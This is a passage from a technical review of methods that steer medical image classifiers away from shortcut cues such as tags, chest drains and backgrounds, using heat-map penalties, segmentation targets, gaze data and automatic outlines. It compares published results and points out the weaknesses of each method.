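ActDiff's large gain on the view task may not come from its penalty. In a wider search for the best settings, Viviano and colleagues got an AUC of 0.71 with λ at about 10⁻¹², which should make the penalty negligible. They suggest that even a tiny penalty is powerful when the masks are small. But the settings from that search also included a learning rate (the size of each training step) about 600 times lower than the standard network's. Slower training, or some other difference in the procedure, could explain the gain. This uncertainty does not affect the comparison of AUC with overlap.

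The methods could also lower performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When disease and view were not linked, the standard network's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for GradMask or RRR, 0.60 for ActDiff, and 0.50 after training on shuffled backgrounds.

### From a good map to a good model

These experiments give reason to doubt that a classifier will work at other hospitals just because a penalty has moved its heat map onto the lungs. GradMask's maps also improved on the site data when site and disease were unlinked, but the AUC hardly changed (0.94 against 0.93).

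One reason is that a cue can lie inside the mask, as the X-ray view does, since it also changes how the lungs look.

As with Attri-Net, the penalty directly trains the map, so a cleaner gradient map is mainly evidence that training worked as intended. On the site task, occlusion maps also agreed more with the mask after training with GradMask or ActDiff, so the change was not limited to gradient maps.

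A map that highlights a cue is also unreliable evidence that the classifier relies on it. The classifier trained on shuffled backgrounds classified the images correctly even though its maps highlighted the box. Inserting and removing the cue would test reliance more directly.

Viviano and colleagues used small datasets with large shifts, and they caution that map quality and generalisation may still be related in other settings. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, found a weak relationship in everyday photographs. They scored how well each model's map separated the object from its background. These scores explained about 40% of the differences in accuracy between models when the objects were given misleading backgrounds, but they did not correlate positively with accuracy on ordinary photographs.

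Chang and colleagues found that a strong gradient penalty improved the map score on the misleading photographs from 58.2 to 61.2 but lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 45.9%. Adding training copies with shuffled backgrounds gave a similar map score, 61.6, and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Viviano and colleagues chose λ using validation images in which the link was reversed, but a developer who splits a single collection at random has no such images. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the same link in the training and validation sets, and set λ to 1.

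On the site task, GradMask still raised the test AUC from 0.64 to 0.74, and training on shuffled backgrounds raised it to 0.78. On the view task, no penalty helped. The standard network and GradMask both scored 0.92 on validation images and 0.37 on test images, and shuffled backgrounds raised the test AUC only to 0.43. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking the validation images from a different environment, even if the developer does not know exactly how it differs.

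Ross and colleagues suggest a rule that needs no such images. The developer increases λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. In their tests on digit images, a tenfold error in λ made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The rule may not transfer to harder tasks, since Kina and Petersen describe methods for reducing shortcuts as highly sensitive to regularisation strength. They also point out that methods which change a network's internal features do not work when the image encoder is frozen. ActDiff, for example, would have no effect because the activations it compares could not change.

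### Masks that are too narrow

A penalty can also fail because the mask excludes useful evidence. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, trained pneumothorax classifiers with ActDiff and RRR, using 1,170 X-rays for training and validation. They tested the classifiers on four other sets of X-rays, three from other hospitals and one of older patients from the original hospital. With masks that outlined only the collapsed area, the average AUC was 0.764 for standard training, 0.751 for RRR and 0.696 for ActDiff.

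To find what the masks had left out, the researchers studied recordings of where an expert looked while labelling X-rays. The expert's gaze covered most of the lungs except the centre. A radiologist confirmed that the outer part of both lungs matters most for this diagnosis, so the researchers drew new masks around it.

With the wider masks, ActDiff's AUC rose to 0.759. Enlarging the original outlines raised it only to 0.717, so the improvement depended on which areas the masks added. Even with the wider masks, ActDiff did not beat standard training until the researchers increased the training and validation data to 8,540 images. The average AUCs were then 0.791 for ActDiff, 0.787 for RRR and 0.775 for standard training. On held-out images from the original collection, standard training was still the best.

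This is discouraging for a small project. Parmar and colleagues had carefully chosen masks and more than a thousand images, but the penalty did not help until they had several times as many images.

### Penalising background relevance

The ISNet (Implicit Segmentation Neural Network) penalises maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, argue that input gradients are too noisy in deep networks to serve as a reliable penalty. The ISNet combines two losses:

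training loss = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heat-map loss

P is between 0 and 1. The main part of the heat-map loss compares relevance outside the mask with relevance inside it, ignoring whether the values are positive or negative:

r = pooled relevance outside the mask / average relevance inside the mask

background loss = ln(1 + r)

The pooling gives more weight to the strongest background pixels, so averaging does not hide a small tag. The loss is 0.69 when r is 1 and about 0.10 when r is 0.1. Because r is a ratio, the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking the whole map, as it could with RRR or GradMask. A second term keeps the relevance inside the mask from vanishing or growing without limit.

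The ISNet penalises the maps for every class. If it penalised only the map for pneumonia, the network could treat a tag as evidence against every other diagnosis, and pneumonia would still score highest. Making the extra maps slows training, but the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one and needs no masks. A later version trains faster by making a map for only one randomly chosen class per image.

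Penalising Grad-CAM maps is less reliable. A cell in the last convolutional layer usually describes the part of the image beneath it, but training can change this. A cell over the lungs can then carry information about a tag elsewhere in the image, so the map doesn't highlight the tag even though it still affects the diagnosis.

Bassi and colleagues added a shape to each training X-ray that revealed whether the patient was healthy, had COVID-19 or had another pneumonia. They then tested the classifiers on images with the usual shape, no shape or a misleading one. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the classes.

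| Method | Usual shape | No shape | Misleading shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| RRR | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Cut out the lungs, then classify | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ISNet | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The shape had no measurable effect on the ISNet. This was also true in a set of only 501 dog photographs, where the ISNet scored about 0.55 whether the shape was the usual one, missing or misleading. A standard network trained without shapes scored 0.56.

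The ISNet also did best on real X-rays from outside sources. For COVID-19, its mean AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for segmenting the lungs first, 0.81 for standard training and 0.78 for RRR. For tuberculosis, the figures were 0.81, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.73, in the same order. But on tuberculosis images from the original sources, the standard network had the higher F1 score (above 0.985, against 0.974), so an ordinary held-out test would have favoured the model that generalised worse.

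These results are much better than those of Viviano and colleagues, but the experiments differ. The COVID-19 training set had 13,932 images, and the planted shapes were localised cues that a mask can exclude. The published intervals reflect uncertainty from the test images but not variation between training runs, which was considerable in the earlier work.

### Copying a teacher's heat maps

A developer can avoid balancing two losses by training a student network to match a teacher's heat maps. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, call this explanation distillation. The teacher is a network that does not rely on the shortcut, for example because the developer trained it on images with the backgrounds replaced by noise. If T and S are the teacher's and student's relevance maps, the loss is

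loss = sum of |T − S| / √(sum of |T| × sum of |S|)

The researchers average this over several resolutions, because coarser maps are easier to match. The student is trained on the original images, which still contain the cues. If the teacher's map gives no relevance to the background, the student lowers its loss by doing the same. No separate classification loss rewards the shortcut, so there is no λ to tune on shifted images.

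The method was tested on photographs in which each type of object always had the same type of background during training. Changing these pairings reduced accuracy from 73% to 10% with standard training, from 85% to 52% when copying only the teacher's predictions, and from 74% to 69% with explanation distillation. The ISNet scored 26% even with the usual backgrounds, so it had failed to learn the task in this test.

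Explanation distillation can also deal with cues on the object itself if the teacher ignores them. However, it had only a small advantage in a test with dogs that wore a different tie for each breed. When the researchers swapped the ties, it was 77% accurate, compared with 75% for copying the teacher's predictions. None of the experiments used medical images, and the researchers planted all the cues.

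### Predicting the outline

Masks can also serve as the training target. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) trained networks to mark the diseased pixels instead of assigning one label to the whole image. They also asked how precise the masks need to be.

Their argument is that the network learns from fewer mislabelled pixels when the disease is marked more precisely. Suppose an image is 40 pixels wide and 40 high, and the disease occupies an 8-by-8 square. A label for the whole image treats all 1,600 pixels as positive, including those of a chest drain elsewhere in the image, although only 4% show disease. With a box that extends four pixels beyond the disease on each side, 25% of the positive pixels show disease. With an exact outline, all of them do, and the drain is labelled negative.

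In the mathematical model, the statistical link between cue and disease within the positive area disappears when the outline is exact. But the link does not always weaken steadily as the outline gets tighter, so a loose box may not help. The model assumes that the cue and the disease never overlap.

The researchers tested this on 12,047 X-rays, with chest drains as the cue for pneumothorax, and on 2,594 skin images with seven cues, including rulers, hair and dark corners. They measured the AUC on test images where the cue and the diagnosis didn't match, such as X-rays of healthy patients with a drain and sick patients without one. For the skin images, they used a test set that reversed the usual links between cues and diagnoses.

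| Training target | X-rays, all | X-rays, discordant | Skin, links reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the whole image | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Box | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Outline | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Boxes brought most of the improvement on X-rays. They brought none on skin images, probably because they covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines did and included more of the cues. In networks trained on outlines, the cues that still mattered most tended to overlap the lesion. Hair always overlapped it, gel bubbles did in about half of the images that contained them, and rulers did in about a fifth. Dark corners rarely overlapped the lesion and mattered least.

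The networks trained on whole-image labels had a different design and did not use the same random changes to the training images, which may account for part of the gap. The comparison between networks trained on boxes and those trained on outlines is fairer because both used the same procedure. Some dependence on drains remained. Saab and colleagues point out that the tip of a drain often lies inside the collapsed area, and that treated collapses may be larger.

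Outlines also helped with fewer training images. With 600 X-rays, half of them showing pneumothorax, the AUC on discordant images was 0.66 with outlines and 0.65 with boxes, compared with 0.46 for about 10,000 X-rays with whole-image labels. Adding a loss that makes the network represent diseased pixels similarly raised the AUC with outlines to 0.70.

The researchers estimate that an outline takes about 45 clicks, a box two and a label one. At one second per click and $100 an hour, outlining the 300 X-rays with pneumothorax would take 3.7 hours longer than labelling them and cost about $370 more. Hooper, Chen and colleagues, in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, add that training networks to draw outlines has also become much cheaper. Outlining the 100 melanomas in the ruler collection would take about 75 minutes, but that collection is a third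 the size of the smallest training set that Saab and colleagues tried.

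## Guiding attention without expert outlines

The penalties described so far need a mask for every training image. Outlining a mole takes less than a minute, but an X-ray or ultrasound scan may require a specialist, whom small projects can rarely afford. Researchers have tried several cheaper sources of guidance, including software that draws the outlines, recordings of radiologists' eye movements, written descriptions of each diagnosis, and a second network trained on a few clean images. With all of them, better heat maps do not reliably improve generalisation.

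### Outlines from a segmentation model

Segmentation foundation models are large networks that outline a structure when a user names it, for example "lungs". Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, used one called Medical SAM3, without training it further, to outline the relevant anatomy in every training image. Their method, Locus, which they released in July 2026, compares each outline with the classifier's Grad-CAM map. It calculates the average heat per pixel inside the outline (the foreground) and outside it (the background), and penalises the classifier only if the background average is higher:

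penalty = max(0, background average − foreground average)

training loss = classification loss + 0.1 × penalty

If the foreground average is 0.2 and the background average is 0.5, the penalty is 0.3, which adds 0.03 to the loss. This is small compared with the classification loss, which is 0.36 for an image to which the classifier gives a 70% probability of the correct diagnosis. If the foreground average is higher than the background average, the penalty is zero, however much heat remains in the background. Hossain and colleagues chose this rule because the background may help with the diagnosis and automatic outlines are often rough.

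The rule can miss a small tag because it averages the heat over the whole background. Suppose a 7-by-7 map has 16 cells over the lungs and 33 elsewhere. A tag fills one background cell with the maximum heat of 1, the rest of the background has none, and the lungs average 0.1. The background average is about 0.03, which is below the lungs' average, so there is no penalty even though the tag is the hottest spot on the map. The ISNet's loss, by contrast, gives extra weight to the strongest background pixels.

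### Locus on small datasets

The smallest datasets in the study were a public collection of 780 breast ultrasound images and 510 MRI recordings of beating hearts. On the ultrasound images, the researchers compared Locus only with plain training. Accuracy rose from 86.73% to 87.76%, which matches an increase from 85 to 86 correct answers on 98 test images. With a penalty weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, Locus got one fewer image right than plain training.

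The table shows how accurately the classifiers detected scarring in the heart recordings. They include one that was given only the area inside the automatic outline and one trained with outlines drawn by experts.

| Network | Plain training | Masked input | Expert outlines | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 76.40% | 79.78% | 79.78% | 83.15% |
| EfficientNet | 81.69% | 81.23% | 81.65% | 84.27% |
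| DenseNet | 78.32% | 80.88% | 78.37% | 82.02% |

Locus did best with all three networks, which is more convincing than the ultrasound result. But the ResNet figures are consistent with a test set of 89 recordings, in which case Locus got only six more right than plain training and three more than each of the other two methods. The table doesn't include variation between training runs. The method with expert outlines also used a different training objective, so its lower scores don't show that automatic outlines are better than expert ones.

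Hossain and colleagues do not report testing Locus on images from a hospital absent from the training data. They tested robustness by changing the brightness and contrast of chest X-rays, blurring them and adding noise. Accuracy fell less with Locus than with plain training, but these changes affect images of sick and healthy patients alike, so they leave any link between a tag and the diagnosis in place. They also did not plant a cue or measure accuracy on discordant images. Their results therefore show somewhat better accuracy on familiar data but provide little evidence about shortcuts.

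### Radiologists' gaze

An eye tracker can record where a radiologist looks during an ordinary reading, so the radiologist doesn't have to draw anything extra. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides each image into 196 patches, keeps the 49 that received the most gaze, and sets the others to zero before the transformer's first layer. It adds all the original patches back just before the last layer to avoid losing useful context, so a tag outside the radiologist's gaze can still affect the diagnosis through that layer.

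They tested the method on 416 smaller images cut from 410 mammograms. Accuracy was 92.77%, compared with 83.13% for the same transformer without gaze data and 91.57% for ResNet-50. These figures fit a test set of 83 images, on which the method would have got eight more right than the plain transformer but only one more than ResNet-50. They split the data by cropped image rather than by patient, so images of the same woman may be in both the training and test sets.

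The result also depended on the method for turning gaze into a mask. Keeping only a single square of 49 patches around the most-viewed point reduced accuracy to 79.52%, below that of the transformer without gaze. On 1,170 chest X-rays, the better mask raised accuracy from 81.20% to 85.60%, but the AUC stayed about the same (0.745 without gaze and 0.741 with it).

Ma and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps by eye to check whether gaze guidance had corrected shortcuts, and judged that the maps had improved for 264 of the 410 mammograms. They did not test the result by inserting or removing a suspected cue.

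Gaze can also reveal the diagnosis, since radiologists look differently at an image once they have found something. In *FixationFormer*, Beckmann and Risse (2026) trained a network on eye movements alone. It distinguished heart failure, pneumonia and healthy patients with 60% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. A classifier that receives gaze as an input may therefore be copying the radiologist's conclusion. It also needs a radiologist to read every new image. Using gaze only during training avoids both problems.

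Beckmann and Risse gave their own classifier the image and gaze data. On about 1,000 X-rays, accuracy was 84.1% with gaze and 81.5% without. On a pneumothorax dataset of more than 3,000 images, gaze made no real difference (86.4% against 86.3% for the better of their two designs). They also retested GazeGNN, an earlier gaze method with a published accuracy of 83%. Its developers had used the test set to decide when to stop training. When Beckmann and Risse used a separate validation set instead, accuracy was 71%.

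An eye-tracking recording of a whole reading covers the radiologist's search for every possible disease, so much of it is unrelated to the diagnosis a developer wants to teach the classifier. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (2026) tries to extract the part related to one finding. Earlier work did this by matching eye movements with the radiologist's dictation, starting 1.5 seconds before they mentioned the finding.

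### Corrections from written descriptions

Experts can describe a disease in a sentence or two much faster than they can outline it in hundreds of images. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, to turn such descriptions into masks. Their method corrects an already trained classifier:

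1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions.
2. Compute a heat map for each image with a version of SHAP, and divide the map into seven areas around concentrations of positive heat.
3. Give the vision-language model the image, the areas and the written description, and ask whether each area is relevant to the diagnosis.
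4. Combine the irrelevant areas into a mask.
5. Continue training the classifier with the RRR penalty on gradients inside that mask.

The first step worked well on knee X-rays to which the researchers had added letter tags. Tags appeared in 56% of the images it selected, compared with 25% of a random selection.

The knee classifier was trained on 1,000 images, with tags on half of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The skin classifier was trained on 3,600, with coloured plasters beside half of the benign lesions and ten of the malignant ones. The table shows averages over seven seeds. The average accuracy weights each combination of label and cue equally.

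| Method | Knee, worst group | Knee, average | Skin, worst group | Skin, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.0% | 58.8% | 23.0% | 74.0% |
| Vision-language corrections | 19.1% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 74.9% |
| Discarding images to equalise groups | 34.6% | 48.7% | 50.9% | 63.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 2.6% | 57.1% | 17.7% | 68.7% |

The corrections greatly improved accuracy on the worst group without lowering average accuracy, but the classifiers still misclassified more than half of that group. Discarding images looks better on the worst group, but on the knee data it produced a classifier whose average accuracy was no better than guessing.

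The main experiments used GPT-4o as the vision-language model, and it judged the areas in the knee images with 87% accuracy. GPT-5 judged them with 100% accuracy, but using it increased the gain in worst-group accuracy only from 16 to 20 points. Mistaken judgements were therefore not the main reason the knee classifier remained poor.

The prompts for the vision-language model, printed in the supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026), listed plasters and the letters R and L as spurious. The experiment on knee images therefore tested whether the method could remove a known cue, not whether it could discover one. On the skin images, the vision-language model marked every area outside the lesion as irrelevant, so the penalty could also cover cues that the prompt did not name.

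### A teacher trained on a few clean images

A developer who has no descriptions or outlines may still have a few images without the cue. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, trained a teacher on such images and used its gradient maps to decide which parts of the other images a student network should ignore. They put a pixel in the mask if its gradient was less than 1% of the highest in the image. The student then paid a penalty for activity in those places:

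penalty = average over chosen layers of [sum of activations inside the mask]

The researchers shrink the mask to fit each layer's grid. Unlike RRR, the penalty does not require gradients of gradients, so training needed about a quarter of the time and half the memory that RRR did.

They added letters to children's chest X-rays to indicate whether the child had pneumonia, and to knee X-rays to indicate the grade of arthritis. They swapped or shuffled the letters for testing. The table shows the F1 score for pneumonia, where higher is better, and the average error in arthritis grade, where lower is better. The teacher in the third row trained on 1% of the training images, about 50 X-rays in the pneumonia task.

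| Training | Pneumonia, DenseNet | Pneumonia, ResNet | Pneumonia, VGG | Knee, DenseNet | Knee, ResNet | Knee, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| Random masks | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Masks from the teacher | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Exact masks of the letters | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
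| No letters in training | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

For pneumonia, the teacher's masks worked almost as well as exact ones. The students also did much better than the teacher, which had an F1 score of only 0.67, because they learned the diagnosis from all the labelled images and used the teacher only for its masks.

The method only partly worked on the knee images. ResNet did no better with the teacher's masks than with random ones. VGG still relied on the letters, since its error was 0.21 when they matched the grade and 0.89 when they did not.

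The knee teacher had learned almost nothing about arthritis, with an average error of 1.22 grades, but its masks still helped two of the three networks. They may have helped mainly by covering the edges of the image, where even a poor network responds weakly. A fixed mask over the edges would have been a useful control, because a small team could draw one without a teacher.

Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength using validation images with swapped or shuffled letters. A developer could make such images only after identifying the cue.

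### Training heat maps to resemble lung masks

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, train a classifier against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator sees either a lung mask or the classifier's heat map and learns to tell them apart. The classifier learns to diagnose the patient while producing maps that the discriminator mistakes for masks:

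classifier's loss = classification loss + 0.5 × [−log(probability that the discriminator gives to "real mask")]

The maps are class activation maps, a predecessor of Grad-CAM that combines the last feature maps using the final layer's weights. After training, the developer removes the discriminator, and the classifier needs no masks for new patients.

The researchers wanted to reduce "framing sensitivity", which they define as a change in the prediction when the surroundings of the evidence change. But they measured it as the share of heat outside the lung mask:

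framing sensitivity = heat outside the mask / all heat

As with the earlier penalties, training lowers this number directly. Changing the borders or letters and recording the predictions would have tested the definition itself.

Adding the discriminator also raised the F1 score, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant (p = 0.012). But all the images came from one public COVID-19 collection, and the researchers report no results from a separate hospital. A segmentation network produced the collection's lung masks. The researchers added altered copies to bring each class to 5,000 images before dividing the data, so versions of the same X-ray could appear in both the training and test sets. Nearly three quarters of the viral pneumonia images were copies, because the collection has only 1,345 originals.

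*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (August 2026), from the same group, replaces the discriminator with a simpler penalty. This penalty resembles the one in Locus but compares total heat instead of average heat. If the lungs cover 30% of an image and the heat is spread evenly, Locus applies no penalty, but this version does because 70% of the heat is outside the lungs.

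The new method also addresses cues inside the lungs. It blurs the lung area, shuffles its parts or halves its brightness, and penalises the classifier if one of these changes affects the score much more than the others. This could discourage reliance on a hospital's typical brightness, but it could also do harm, because a disease may be easier to recognise from texture than from shape. The F1 score of one network rose from 0.899 to 0.931 on the same collection, which the researchers had again expanded with copies before splitting it.

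### When the outline is wrong

A wrong outline can penalise a classifier for relying on signs of disease. Hossain and colleagues found that their segmentation model often outlined only one lung when given a whole X-ray. Suppose this happens on the 7-by-7 map from earlier, with eight cells over each lung. The disease is in the lung that the outline misses, where the classifier's heat averages 0.8. The other lung averages 0.1, and everything else is zero. The missed lung now counts as background, so the background average is 6.4/41, or 0.16, and the classifier receives a penalty of 0.06 for using the right evidence. With both lungs outlined, the foreground average would be 0.45 and the penalty would be zero.

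Dividing the image into parts and outlining the lungs in each part mostly solved this problem. But on skin images with varied texture, the same method broke up the lesion's border and gave worse outlines than using the whole image.

Automatic outlines also failed when the target had low contrast with its surroundings, or when a skin image contained hair or ruler marks. The outlines may therefore be least accurate on images where the classifier might use a ruler as a shortcut. Low contrast could cause a similar problem on chest X-rays, because severe pneumonia makes the lung look as white as the tissue around it. If the software leaves the whitest areas out of the lung outline, the penalty discourages the classifier from using the clearest signs of disease, mostly in sick patients.

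Segments that follow visible edges can also contain both the cue and the anatomy. Koebler and colleagues replaced their heat-based areas with segments from a general segmentation model, which often put the tag and parts of the knee in the same segment. The vision-language model's judgements were as accurate as before, but the gain in worst-group accuracy fell from 16 to 11 points.

With a few hundred images, a developer can check all the outlines, redraw the bad ones and count the errors in each class. This takes much less time than drawing every outline.

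### Cues that a correct outline lets through

Automatic outlines, like expert masks, do not exclude cues that overlap the anatomy, such as a chest drain. Gaze data has the same weakness, because a radiologist may look at a drain to check its position, which marks the drain as important.

Diffuse cues also pass, and Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not isolate them. They tested it on skin images with altered brightness, contrast or focus, and the corrected classifier lost 2 to 6 percentage points less accuracy than the original. As with Locus, none of these changes was linked to the diagnosis, so the test does not show how the corrected classifier would perform with a diffuse shortcut.

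The guidance also requires the developer to know where the evidence is. Hossain and colleagues give the example of microscope images of tumours, where it is unclear whether the surrounding cells should count as relevant.

### Better maps with the same shortcut

A classifier can satisfy a penalty on its heat map and still use the cue. Zhang and colleagues trained VGG on the knee X-rays with the RRR penalty and exact masks of the letters, and measured how much of the letters' area fell within the strongest quarter of the gradient map. The share was 66% without the penalty and 2% with it, so an auditor would have seen almost no sign of the letters. But in the network's deeper layers, the letters' area still lay entirely within the strongest quarter of the activations, and shuffling the letters raised the average error from 0.28 to 1.17 grades.

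People can be misled in the same way. Koebler and colleagues showed heat maps from before and after correction, for both knee and skin images, to 18 people with a background in data science. In 86% of cases, the participants thought the later maps matched their expectations better. But the corrected knee classifier still misdiagnosed about four in five arthritic knees that had a tag.
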